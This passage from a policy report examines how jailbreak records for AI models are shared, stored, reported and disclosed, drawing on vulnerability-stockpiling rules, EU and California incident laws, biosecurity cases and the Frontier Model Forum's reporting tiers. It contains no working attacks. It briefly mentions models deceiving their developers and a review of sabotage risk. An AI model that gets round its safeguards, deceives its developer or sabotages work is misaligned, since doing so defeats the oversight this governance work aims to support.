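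The June order contains terms that would suit jailbreak reports better. It calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to powerful models, subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and permitted use. The government could apply the same terms to records of how to get past those models' safeguards, though the order does not mention such records.

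### Keeping a weakness for government use

The NSA kept the Windows flaw behind EternalBlue secret for years, until the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's tools. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to keep such flaws secret. When an agency learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known, it submits the flaw and recommends either telling the maker or keeping it secret. Other agencies have five business days to agree or object. If they cannot settle a disagreement, a board with members from about ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. The board weighs how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable the flaw is for spying or law enforcement. It reviews each secret flaw again every year.

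The government published these rules in November 2017, amid concern about stolen hacking tools (The Washington Times, 2017). They favour disclosure in most cases. But the NSA runs the secretariat, and agencies can hold back a flaw they obtained under a confidentiality agreement with an outside supplier. Outsiders know little about the results. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, told a hacker conference in 2016 that the NSA's stockpile was much smaller than most of the audience assumed, according to Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016). The government later said it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, without saying how many it had kept.

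Through this process, the government decides whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw. A developer that reports a jailbreak of its own model already knows about it, so the government cannot prevent the repair by keeping quiet. However, an agency could use the weakness until the repair is ready, or try the technique on other companies' models without warning those companies. The risk of the government withholding a flaw is greater when its own testers discover the jailbreak, because the developer may then depend on them to learn of it.

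There is no public evidence that any agency has kept a jailbreak for its own use. An agency would have little reason to keep one for a cooperative domestic company's model, since both CAISI and AISI have received models with protections removed. It would have more reason if a foreign company made the model, or if the developer refused to allow a certain use. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over the company's refusal to allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. An agency that could not get an unrestricted model by contract might find a jailbreak useful.

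It is also unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under the process, for much the same reason that it fits the 2015 law poorly. If it doesn't, an agency could keep one secret without review by the board. Developers can fill this gap by contract. A testing agreement could limit the institute to evaluation and defence, forbid it to pass prompts to intelligence agencies, and require it to report each finding to the developer within a few days. The agreement would bind the institute more reliably than the rest of the government, which can sometimes obtain the same material by legal order.

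### The breach of the chemical-security tool

From 2007 to 2023, American facilities that held dangerous chemicals had to report them to the government. Facilities the government judged high-risk also submitted assessments of their weak points and security plans. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises the rest of the government on cyber defence, kept these documents in an online system called the Chemical Security Assessment Tool.

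Between 23 and 26 January 2024, hackers broke into the system through a remote-access product made by Ivanti. They installed a program that let them send commands, and they accessed it several times over two days. CISA found no evidence that they had taken any documents. It said the files were encrypted and the keys were hidden from the part of the system the hackers had reached. But it could not rule out unauthorised access, and in June it notified the facilities and individuals concerned.

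Four days before the break-in, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in Ivanti's products. Despite its expertise, it could not protect its own copy in time. A smaller office holding weakness records from several AI developers would be unwise to assume it could do better.

Congress had let the chemical-security programme expire in July 2023, but CISA's system still held its detailed files six months later. Deleting the files or taking them offline would have removed most of the risk. CISA might reasonably have expected Congress to revive the programme, and it would then have needed the files again. A government that receives jailbreaks has less excuse for keeping them, because the developer has the originals and can supply them again.

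The law exempted the chemical-security files from public-records requests, but that did not stop a hacker. The encryption seems to have helped more. A developer therefore needs to ask about legal protection and computer security separately. When sharing a jailbreak, the developer could also keep the encryption key, so that officials could open the prompt only when the developer released the key for a particular test.

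### Duties to report

Nearly all the sharing described so far is voluntary. China's two-day rule for software flaws is an exception, and the EU now has a somewhat similar rule. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report any flaw that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the flaw, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The reports go through a shared platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold.

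More than 50 security specialists objected to an earlier draft in an open letter in October 2023. They warned that dozens of government bodies would learn about unpatched flaws, that some governments might use the flaws for spying, and that attackers would try to steal the collected records. They also feared that researchers would stop reporting flaws to companies if each report could trigger a notice to the government. They wanted a ban on using the flaws for intelligence and a reporting deadline that started only once a fix existed.

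Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline and added no general ban on intelligence use, but they responded to some of the concerns. The rule does not apply to a flaw that only good-faith researchers have exploited. The 72-hour notice has to describe only the general nature of the flaw and the attack, so a company does not have to hand over working code. In exceptional cases, the team that receives a notice can delay passing it on.

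These limits matter because a notice could have many recipients. If it reached teams in all 27 member states and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24%. A leak would do much less harm if the notice contained only a general description. The objectors' alternative would have reduced that harm further, but governments would not have learned of some attacks while they were under way. Early warning seems justified for flaws that attackers are already using, since at least one hostile group knows about them anyway.

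The Act would rarely apply to a jailbreak. It covers products, including the remote computing that a product needs to work, so a chatbot's phone app could qualify while a service used only through a website might not. Even then, the duty applies only if somebody has used the jailbreak maliciously, which excludes one that only a tester has found. It is also doubtful whether getting forbidden answers through one's own account counts as exploiting a flaw in the sense the Act intends.

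Laws written specifically for AI don't cover a weakness that hasn't yet caused harm. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, but an incident counts as serious only if it involves actual harm, such as a death or major damage to critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice for these developers sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

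California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include catastrophic harm, some injuries that follow the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. The definition does not cover a working jailbreak that has not yet harmed anyone.

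| Route | What it covers | Does it reach an unpatched jailbreak that nobody has misused? | Protection from public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary report to CAISI or AISI | Whatever the developer agrees to send | Yes | Exemptions in freedom-of-information law, judged case by case |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws, voluntarily | No | Possible under the 2015 law, if it is in force and the sender meets its conditions |
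| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited product flaws and severe security incidents | No | Officials must keep reports confidential |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving harm | No | Officials must keep reports confidential |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | No | Exempt from the state's public-records law |

A developer might have to report the theft of its weakness records even though it doesn't have to report the records themselves. The EU code of practice gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires reports of severe incidents that affect a product's security. Whether the theft of a file of jailbreaks meets either description is untested. California's SB 53 would require a report only if the theft led to one of the harms listed in the law. In California, at least, a company could therefore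 still keep such a theft secret, as Microsoft did when its bug reports were stolen in 2013.

### What to send, and when

No law in the table would require a developer to tell a government about a universal jailbreak that gives biological weapons advice and has no known fix. This is a gap, because only the developer would decide how long the public should bear the risk. But a duty to report every jailbreak would be worse. If the earlier hypothetical developer with 54 live records sent every prompt to the government, and officials kept each one until the weakness was fixed, the government would hold another 54 copies from that company alone.

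The duty could instead depend on how severe the jailbreak is and whether the developer can repair it quickly:

| Situation | When to tell the government | What to send |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is using the jailbreak to prepare serious harm | Immediately | Who is affected, what the person obtained, and any evidence that identifies them |
| Severe jailbreak with no fix expected within days | Within about three days of confirming it | Severity, affected models, interim protections and expected repair date |
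| Severe jailbreak that the developer has already fixed | In a regular summary | Severity and the time taken to fix it |
| Minor or narrow jailbreak | In a regular summary | Totals only |

None of these notices needs to contain the prompt. They should go to one technical office, such as CAISI or AISI, which can assess a finding before warning the people who can restrict a model. In the Fable 5 case, the warning instead went from a chief executive to a cabinet secretary, and the order followed before the two sides agreed on what the finding meant.

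Officials could reasonably object that a notice without the prompt forces them to rely on the developer's own rating of how serious a jailbreak is, which the developer has reasons to understate. Government testers could check the rating by running the prompt on the developer's systems and taking away only the result. They would also need the right to try the prompt on the public service, in case the developer had given them a better-protected copy of the model.

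## What does biosecurity teach about restricting dangerous findings?

Biologists debated who should see dangerous findings long before AI developers had jailbreaks to protect. In 2011 an American advisory board tried to keep the details of two influenza experiments from the public while giving them to researchers who needed them. It gave up a few months later, partly because no organisation would run such a scheme. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft set one up for data on a weakness in the software that screens DNA orders. The DNA case closely resembles that of a jailbreak archive, but jailbreaks differ from viruses in ways that matter for deciding who gets access.

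### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that seldom infects people but often kills those it infects. Lewis, Millett and colleagues report in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that laboratories confirmed 860 human cases between 2003 and early 2018, 454 of them fatal. The virus did not spread reliably from person to person. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference that his laboratory had produced a version that spread between ferrets, the animals researchers use most often to study human flu. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who runs laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result with a different experiment. The US government had funded both projects, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*.

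Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The editors asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, to review both papers. The board feared that somebody could use them to start a pandemic deadlier than the one in 1918 (*Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*). In December it voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the work. It accepted that the results might help with vaccines, treatments and monitoring wild birds, but judged that these benefits did not justify the risk (*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*). According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, nobody had previously withheld the results of publicly funded research on these grounds after scientists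 had submitted them to a journal.

The board's chair said that people with a legitimate need should still receive the details, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. The journals were to print shortened papers in March 2012, and authorised researchers were to get the full versions. But the people who watch for dangerous flu strains work in many countries, and somebody would have had to decide which of them qualified, send them the full papers and discourage them from passing copies on.

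In February a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva led to a letter calling for full publication, signed by 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries. Days later the US government asked the board to consider revised manuscripts, which had more detail on how easily the viruses spread. At the end of March the board reversed itself, backing publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

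*One Study, Two Paths* gives two reasons for the reversal. Most of the board had come to think the research was less dangerous than it first seemed. Board member Ken Berns added that there was no good international way to get the details to the people who needed them, and that "no agency was willing to take it on". New evidence about a virus is a good reason to change a decision. The lack of a willing agency did not make the papers less dangerous, but it left the board to choose between telling everyone and withholding the details from people who might have used them for defence. It is hard to know how much each reason counted. Six members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full.

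A restricted-access scheme therefore has to exist before the dangerous result does. The board had about three months between its first vote and the planned publication date, too little to find a custodian and agree on rules across several legal systems. The Dutch government tried to use export controls instead, much as the US government did with Fable 5 fourteen years later. An AI developer with a severe jailbreak may have only days, so it needs to have already chosen reviewers, written criteria, set up a secure channel and tested them on a harmless example.

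Ehrlich, a retired judge, wrote in *H5N1* (2014) that there was still no consensus on how to oversee biological research with both peaceful and harmful uses.

### Arguments for and against secrecy

Lewis and colleagues think findings should not be ranked on a single scale from open to secret, because the danger of a finding depends on who might misuse it. If the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, they probably know the easy ideas already or will soon work them out, so publishing those ideas does little harm and may help defenders. But when there are many unskilled attackers, even an easy idea can be a step that many of them would never have managed alone. The danger of a stolen jailbreak also depends on who might use it.

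Many harmful projects require several pieces of knowledge. Lewis and colleagues regard the piece hardest to discover as the most dangerous to release, and a piece as less dangerous when many others are still missing. By this reasoning, the record of a jailbreak that yields only textbook chemistry needs less protection than the record of one that gets a model to explain a practical step specialists normally learn from one another.

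The mousepox case shows how hard it can be to decide whether to publish a dangerous finding. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so readers worried that the same change might let smallpox escape its vaccine. Supporters of publication argued that another team might otherwise make the same change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Some experts also thought the paper was useful because it showed that vaccines alone might not be enough, which encouraged work on drugs. Critics replied that it brought only danger. Another group at the same institution argued that the result was predictable and that nobody should have done the experiment.

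Secrecy can also preserve a mistake. In 2013 two papers described what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. The researchers withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment was available. This also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the organism, they found that an existing antitoxin did work. Outside checks would have exposed the error sooner, but the error itself had made secrecy seem necessary. If only the developer has graded a jailbreak, a similar error could go uncorrected, whether it overstates or understates the danger.

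Lewis and colleagues quote a commentary that called it unethical to hold back competing researchers for personal or commercial reasons. They also report the broader argument that scientists need to exchange knowledge freely to learn which threats are real, and that censorship drives worrying research out of sight. This argument is persuasive where many people can contribute to a defence, but less so for the exact wording of a jailbreak, because usually only the developer can repair the model.

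A warning can also draw attention to the danger. According to Lewis and colleagues, Japan took Western countries' public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol as a sign that such weapons were useful, and American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. Trying to suppress a finding late can be worse than leaving it alone, because the dispute publicises the finding, attackers learn which approach experts fear most, and researchers who want notoriety are rewarded. Fouchier's work became famous partly because officials tried to restrict it, although he had also described the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

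The harm a warning does depends largely on whether it names the technique. The US order against Fable 5 revealed publicly that officials considered one jailbreak a security threat, but the order itself did not describe the method.

Lewis and colleagues, who take neither side, recommend judging the likely hazard before an experiment starts, and then releasing the results in whatever way helps defenders most relative to attackers. This can mean checking who receives the details, or publishing a discovery without pointing out how someone could misuse it. They also treat uncertainty as a reason for caution, since underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. The botulinum case suggests a limit to this rule, because caution there helped to prolong the uncertainty.

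Researchers can also limit how much hazardous material they create. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who find a flaw in DNA screening to take as few steps as possible towards a real biological danger. Similarly, someone testing a chatbot could stop once the model has clearly begun to give forbidden help. But a specialist can't judge how dangerous the answer would have been without seeing more of it, so the tester could leave any fuller test to staff on the developer's protected network.

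### The DNA-screening case

The closest parallel to an unpatched model weakness is a flaw in the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Scientists who want to study a protein usually buy the DNA that encodes it, and most large suppliers screen each order for similarities to known toxins and pathogens. In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used open-source AI tools to redesign the poison ricin. The new versions had different sequences but, according to computer predictions, would fold into much the same shape. Two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, tested thousands of these versions, and their screening software did not catch them.

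Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues extended the test to 72 proteins (62 toxins and 10 viral proteins) in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). They generated more than 70,000 variants and ran them through four screening tools. They did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that laboratory tests would be an important check but that treaties against biological weapons might prohibit them (Michigan Public, *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures*, 2025).

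The researchers now had a file of inputs that got past a safety filter still in use, much like a jailbreak archive, and had to decide whom to tell. Jacob Beal, whose company makes one of the screening tools, helped set the rule that they could tell anyone with the skill and software to repeat the experiment within a few hours. For such people, he said, "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them" (Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*). The rule is easy to apply and reveals little that these people couldn't soon work out themselves. It would also work well for jailbreaks, except that some people with the necessary skill may have bad intentions, so a developer would also have to check who the person was.

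Wittmann told Microsoft Research that all the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two. The team then tested whether the repairs worked on other proteins. It kept the project confidential until about July 2024, when it gave suppliers around the world the details through their industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. This was the kind of coordinated disclosure that software companies use.

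Before the patches, two of the four tools did fairly well, one gave mixed results and one missed most of the variants, according to press coverage quoted by Schneier (2025), in *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*. The weakest flagged only about 23%. After three of the makers updated their tools, average detection reached 72% of all variants, according to Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports 97% after the patch. The figures differ because the higher one covers only the variants most likely to keep the original protein's function. Many of the others probably would not fold properly, so missing them matters less.

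Like most patches for jailbreaks, these were partial, and they do nothing at suppliers that don't screen orders. Schneier expects AI to get better at designing dangerous proteins faster than at detecting them, but the evidence so far is more reassuring. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave the tools a harder test and found that they still worked well against widely used design software, although two had to be upgraded. They warn that this would change if AI learned to design working proteins with little resemblance to natural ones.

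### Who may see the screening data

Patching the first weakness took two weeks at most, but the team then needed between a year and a half and two years to decide what to publish. Some officials and outside experts advised publishing everything so that other people could build better defences, while others advised publishing as little as possible. The team first left out sensitive details, and the reviewers for *Science* asked for some of them back. In the end, the team published the paper and placed the riskier material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that decides who may have it.

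Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS told Microsoft Research that the team sorted the material by asking how much easier each item would make an attacker's work, compared with running the open-source tools from scratch. Anthropic uses the same test of uplift for jailbreaks. The test allowed the team to publish more in 2025 than it had in a draft the year before. Three groups of material remained restricted, and each has a counterpart among records of AI model weaknesses.

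| Restricted material | Why it is sensitive | Closest weakness record |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigned protein sequences | Saves the work of generating them | Untested jailbreak prompts |
| The sequences, with a note of which ones the software caught | Shows which ones get through | Prompts marked as working or blocked |
| The code that produces them | Can generate new ones | An automated attack tool |

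The middle row is relevant to AI developers because a test result can make a harmless-looking list much more dangerous. A developer could keep its prompts and results in separate files, linked only by a number, so that someone who stole the prompts would still have to find out which ones worked.

Applicants tell IBBIS their identity, their affiliation and why they want the material. Those without an affiliation can explain why they have none. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Alexanian said the committee asks what should keep someone out, since most people with a recognisable institution and a sensible reason should get in. If IBBIS refuses a request, it gives the applicant its reasons and invites a response.

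Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that material in the scheme can lose its restricted status once the risk has subsided, and that another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS can no longer do the job. The team gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews indefinitely. The H5N1 board had no custodian and no money for one. AI start-ups close or change hands, so a company that holds jailbreaks for widely used open-weight models should decide in advance who would inherit the files.

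The main weakness of the scheme is that approved researchers receive the material itself and could lose it, just as outside testers could lose their jailbreaks. IBBIS also hasn't published, at least not prominently, how many people have applied, how many it has refused or how long decisions take. The best sign that the scheme is useful is that Wittmann and colleagues used it again for the sensitive data in their follow-up study, published in July 2026, and so didn't have to invent a new arrangement.

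### Graded levels for biological data

IBBIS's tiers cover the results of a single project. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, February 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for pathogen data in general, because AI models trained on such data might help someone design a dangerous virus. The controls become stricter at each level. The first level covers most biological data and carries no restrictions. The second covers basic data on viruses, such as genetic sequences. The third covers data on the traits of animal viruses, and the fourth covers data on the traits of human viruses, such as how easily they spread. The fifth covers data on human viruses altered in ways that make them more dangerous.

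Under this plan, most data would get a level based on their type, so nobody would have to debate each result from scratch. A developer could treat its weakness records similarly. Any working jailbreak that concerns biological weapons would start at the top level, and an assessor could move it down later. Some harmless findings would get too much protection for a few days, but that seems a minor drawback compared with leaving a dangerous file on an ordinary server during an argument like the one over H5N1.

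*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes a similar plan for the AI tools themselves. The plan includes tiers based on each tool's risk, criteria for who counts as a legitimate user, and ways to check users' identity.

Restrictions on data have limits. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) cites evidence that leaving viral data out of training weakens a model's abilities in this area. However, if the data are still on the internet, somebody else can train the finished model on them, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes. Jaspreet Pannu, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, told Axios that developers are guessing which data to exclude because they have no expert guidance. The biosecurity specialist Jaime Yassif supports managed access but considers it an open question how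 broad the restrictions should be.

Controls could also slow the response to an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the proposed levels would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. Even a one-week review would have delayed the design if it had applied to the genome. Such a scheme therefore needs a rule for emergencies.

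The proposed levels have had little practical use so far. In May 2026, *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) was still urging the US government to replace its agencies' incompatible data agreements with a single tiered system. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, plans tiered access to a new collection of data and AI tools. Hospitals and genetic databases have restricted access to patients' data for years, which shows that such systems can work on a large scale. But they mainly protect patients' privacy, and a leaked weapon design would harm different people than a privacy breach does.

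### Where the comparison fails

Someone who reads a paper on a dangerous virus still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill to make it. Alexanian pointed out that a biological threat can't harm anyone until someone physically makes it, which gives DNA suppliers a chance to intervene. A jailbreak that helps with cyberattacks has no such checkpoint, because the attacker can go from the prompt to the attack without making anything physical. Weapons-related jailbreaks are closer to the biological case, because someone can steal the prompt in seconds but still needs a laboratory to use the answer. The worst outcome of a cyber jailbreak is less severe, but the harm could begin within hours, so developers should not assume that it is safe to share more widely.

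Attackers also seem to be much rarer in biology than in AI, where people try to break chatbots' safeguards every day. In ten years Twist Bioscience referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement, and James Diggans, its head of biosecurity, told NPR that the number of people seriously attempting misuse "may be very close to zero". Companies might miss a careful attacker, so the true number could be higher.

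This difference affects how well an access committee would work. Suppose 200 people a year request restricted material, and the committee refuses 5% of honest applicants and 90% of dishonest ones. If one applicant is dishonest, the committee turns away about ten honest researchers (199 × 0.05) and has a 10% chance of admitting the dishonest one. If 20 are dishonest, it turns away nine honest researchers (180 × 0.05) and admits two dishonest applicants (20 × 0.10) on average. IBBIS's generous approach to applicants makes sense in the first situation. A jailbreak archive would probably face something closer to the second, so its custodian would do better to invite a few known specialists than to take applications from the public.

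Restricting jailbreaks this strictly would also hinder defenders less. Flu laboratories in dozens of countries could have used the H5N1 results to recognise a dangerous strain, and a vaccine might have taken years. For most jailbreaks, only the developer's engineers, a few government testers and the makers of other affected models need the exact prompt.

Biological findings, such as the mutations in the 2012 H5N1 papers, don't expire, and Lewis and colleagues note that such information can become more dangerous as laboratory techniques get cheaper. Many jailbreaks eventually stop working, so records of them need different review rules. A developer can set a date for retesting a prompt and relax its protection if the prompt and close variants no longer work. A retest date would not be appropriate for the harmful answer in the same record, because that information doesn't expire either.

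## What can the public be told, and how can it be checked?

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its protections against biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers that should block dangerous requests did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Announcing such a gap while it is open would tell a malicious contractor that the classifiers are off. But keeping it secret also hides a poor safeguard from customers and officials who might want to act on it.

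The developer usually decides what is too dangerous to publish, and it benefits from silence because bad news about its safeguards can drive away customers or bring new regulation. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) recall in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Unlike Merck, an AI developer can plausibly argue that publishing what it knows would help criminals. It is often right, so outsiders need some way to check its claims without reading the records.

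### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum is the industry body whose members exchange jailbreaks. Its March 2025 *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes dividing the results of biological safety tests among three audiences: the public, trusted networks, and the few people responsible for dealing with the risk. Trusted networks include government agencies, known researchers, other developers and important suppliers.

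| Audience | Information | Main exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question and scientific field | Sensitive sub-fields can stay private |
| Public | General method, with one example question | Remove hazardous details, such as the name of a virus |
| Public | Full methods and results for public benchmarks | None listed |
| Public | Expertise of the people who took part | Can stay general |
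| Public | Models tested | Avoid pointing attackers to a badly protected model |
| Public | Method of analysis | Details that reveal dangerous abilities go to trusted networks |
| Public | Main findings, including the overall level of risk | Nothing about an exploitable weakness until it is fixed |
| Public | Limitations of the study | None listed |
| Trusted networks | Complete threat models (accounts of how someone could cause harm) | Mostly private for the gravest threats |
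| Trusted networks | Detailed methods | Public benchmarks can be open |
| Trusted networks | Detailed interpretation of the results | Some can be public in general terms |
| Trusted networks | Elicitation methods, in outline | Experts disagree |
| Private | Specific model weaknesses | Wider sharing after a patch or a set period |
| Private | Data used to train the model for biological tests | The developer can say what it left out |
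| Private | Private test questions | Sometimes suitable for trusted networks |

Most weakness records belong in the private tier. The developer, the company running the model, the evaluator and national security officials can see a record if they need it to make a decision. Trusted networks may learn that some model has an exploitable weakness, but not which model or how the attack works. The Forum suggests sharing the details more widely once a patch is in place or after a set period, such as 12 months.

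A year is much longer than the 45 days that CERT/CC normally allows for software flaws or the 60 that Transluce generally allows for flaws in AI models. It is also unclear who should be told when the year ends, because the Forum does not define the wider audience and elsewhere in the same document advises against publishing findings about an exploitable weakness until the developer has fixed it. Findings about a weakness with no fix might therefore be shared with other developers after a year but never with the public.

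The advice on naming models is inconsistent too. In one passage the Forum favours naming a model that is already public, so that outside experts can help with the problem. In another it opposes naming a model whose weakness could significantly increase biological risk. Every live record concerns a model that people can already use, so the two rules conflict in the cases that matter most here. The Forum also warns against drawing undue attention to models with inadequate safeguards, which makes it harder for attackers to pick the easiest target but gives the most privacy to the companies with the worst safeguards.

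A company can also reveal a result by how much it withholds. Some experts want more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because there is less to hide and more reason to check the claim. If the model does have the ability, the Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the harmful detail private. Readers who know this can infer from a report with little detail that the model has the ability. A company could avoid this by using the same headings and the same notice about withheld material in every report, though readers would then learn very little from the notice.

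### One finding, written for each audience

In this example, the publisher's chatbot must never reveal how a novel ends, but six testers find a wording that makes it reveal the endings of most novels in the catalogue. The entries below are invented reports of that finding.

| Audience | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Public | "We tested whether chatbots reveal the endings of novels. Six experienced testers worked for two weeks. We are withholding some results." | "Chatbot B revealed the endings of most novels. Severity: high. Reported 3 March, fixed 28 April." |
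| Trusted networks | "One of the chatbots we tested reveals endings in most genres. Finding the method took about seven hours." | "The attack belonged to this general type, and this kind of defence stopped it." |
| Private | "Chatbot B, version 4. The exact wording is attached. It worked on 90% of titles." | "The original record, with the result of each retest." |

The version published before the repair follows the Forum's advice, but a company could publish the same three sentences whether its testers had found ten severe weaknesses or one trivial one. Adding the severity and the date of the report, which researchers could do when an embargo ends, would show that a repair is overdue.

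### The reporting standard for chemical and biological tests

Five months after the Forum's proposal, McCaslin and colleagues published a more demanding standard called STREAM. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. Their checklist applies to chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. It measures how clearly a company reports a test, so a poor test can still score well if it is fully described.

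| Subject | Forum's tiers | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Usually named in public | Exact version, and which safeguards were active |
| Questions | One example with hazardous details removed | One example with the model's response, the number of questions and how they were graded |
| Meaning of the score | General level of risk | Which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out |
| Elicitation | Outline for trusted networks | Public description "in sufficient detail" |
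| Internal disagreement | Not listed | Any notable dispute about the results |
| Details too sensitive to publish | Restrict to a smaller audience | Show them to an independent third party and print its statement |

Whether safeguards were active during testing matters to anyone worried about jailbreaks. If a company tests only the protected model, it may report a low score because the model refused to answer. Someone who gets past the safeguards would then have a more capable assistant than the published result suggests.

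The two documents differ mainly on elicitation. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers didn't try hard enough to bring it out, and readers can't tell which without knowing what the testers did. The Forum records that many experts wanted elicitation methods to be public, but there was not enough agreement to put them in the public tier. The concern was that publishing them could help people misuse models. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the hours spent on elicitation and general principles, such as whether the model had tools.

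This compromise seems reasonable if the company also reports how much the effort helped. AISI, for example, reported how much two weeks of work had improved a model's score on cyber exercises. Readers learned that the untuned score understated the model's ability, and attackers did not get the set-up. The compromise is less satisfactory when a company uses a low score to claim that its model is safe. Someone outside the company then needs to read the full method and judge whether a better one would have changed the result.

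### What the law lets a company leave out

No law requires developers to publish their weakness records. California, New York and the European Union have rules on public safety documents, which could mention a weakness. All three let companies remove sensitive passages from these documents.

California's SB 53 lets a developer cut material from the documents it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years.

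New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 let developers redact their published safety protocols to protect public safety and privacy, and to withhold trade secrets and legally protected information. Developers had to keep the full protocol for as long as they offered the model and for five years afterward, and show it to state officials on request. They did not have to explain the redactions publicly. By the time the governor signed the bill that December, she and the legislature had agreed to amend it to bring it closer to California's law.

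Companies that sign the EU's code of practice publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the code does not appear to require them to explain each omission publicly. The European Commission's AI Office gets the full report, except for material that national security law prevents the company from sharing. Companies keep their safety documentation for at least ten years.

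California's duty to explain gives the public more information, but the EU's approach is a stronger check because an official can read what the company removed. Neither does much about a finding the company never wrote into the document, because there is nothing to cut. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should deter some omissions, but a vague statement about "continuing to improve our safeguards" would be hard to prove false.

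### Reviewers who read the full text

The best-documented reviews of such cuts come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR both the full and the public versions of a report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own would help cause a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed how extensive the cuts were, whether the stated reasons for them were sound, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

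METR found that the cuts were small, marked in the right places and justified on balance. They concerned training methods, the filtering of training data, differences between models and the state of internal research. At METR's suggestion, the final report also mentioned that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Claude Opus 4, though it left out the figure. This let readers see what kind of evidence METR had relied on.

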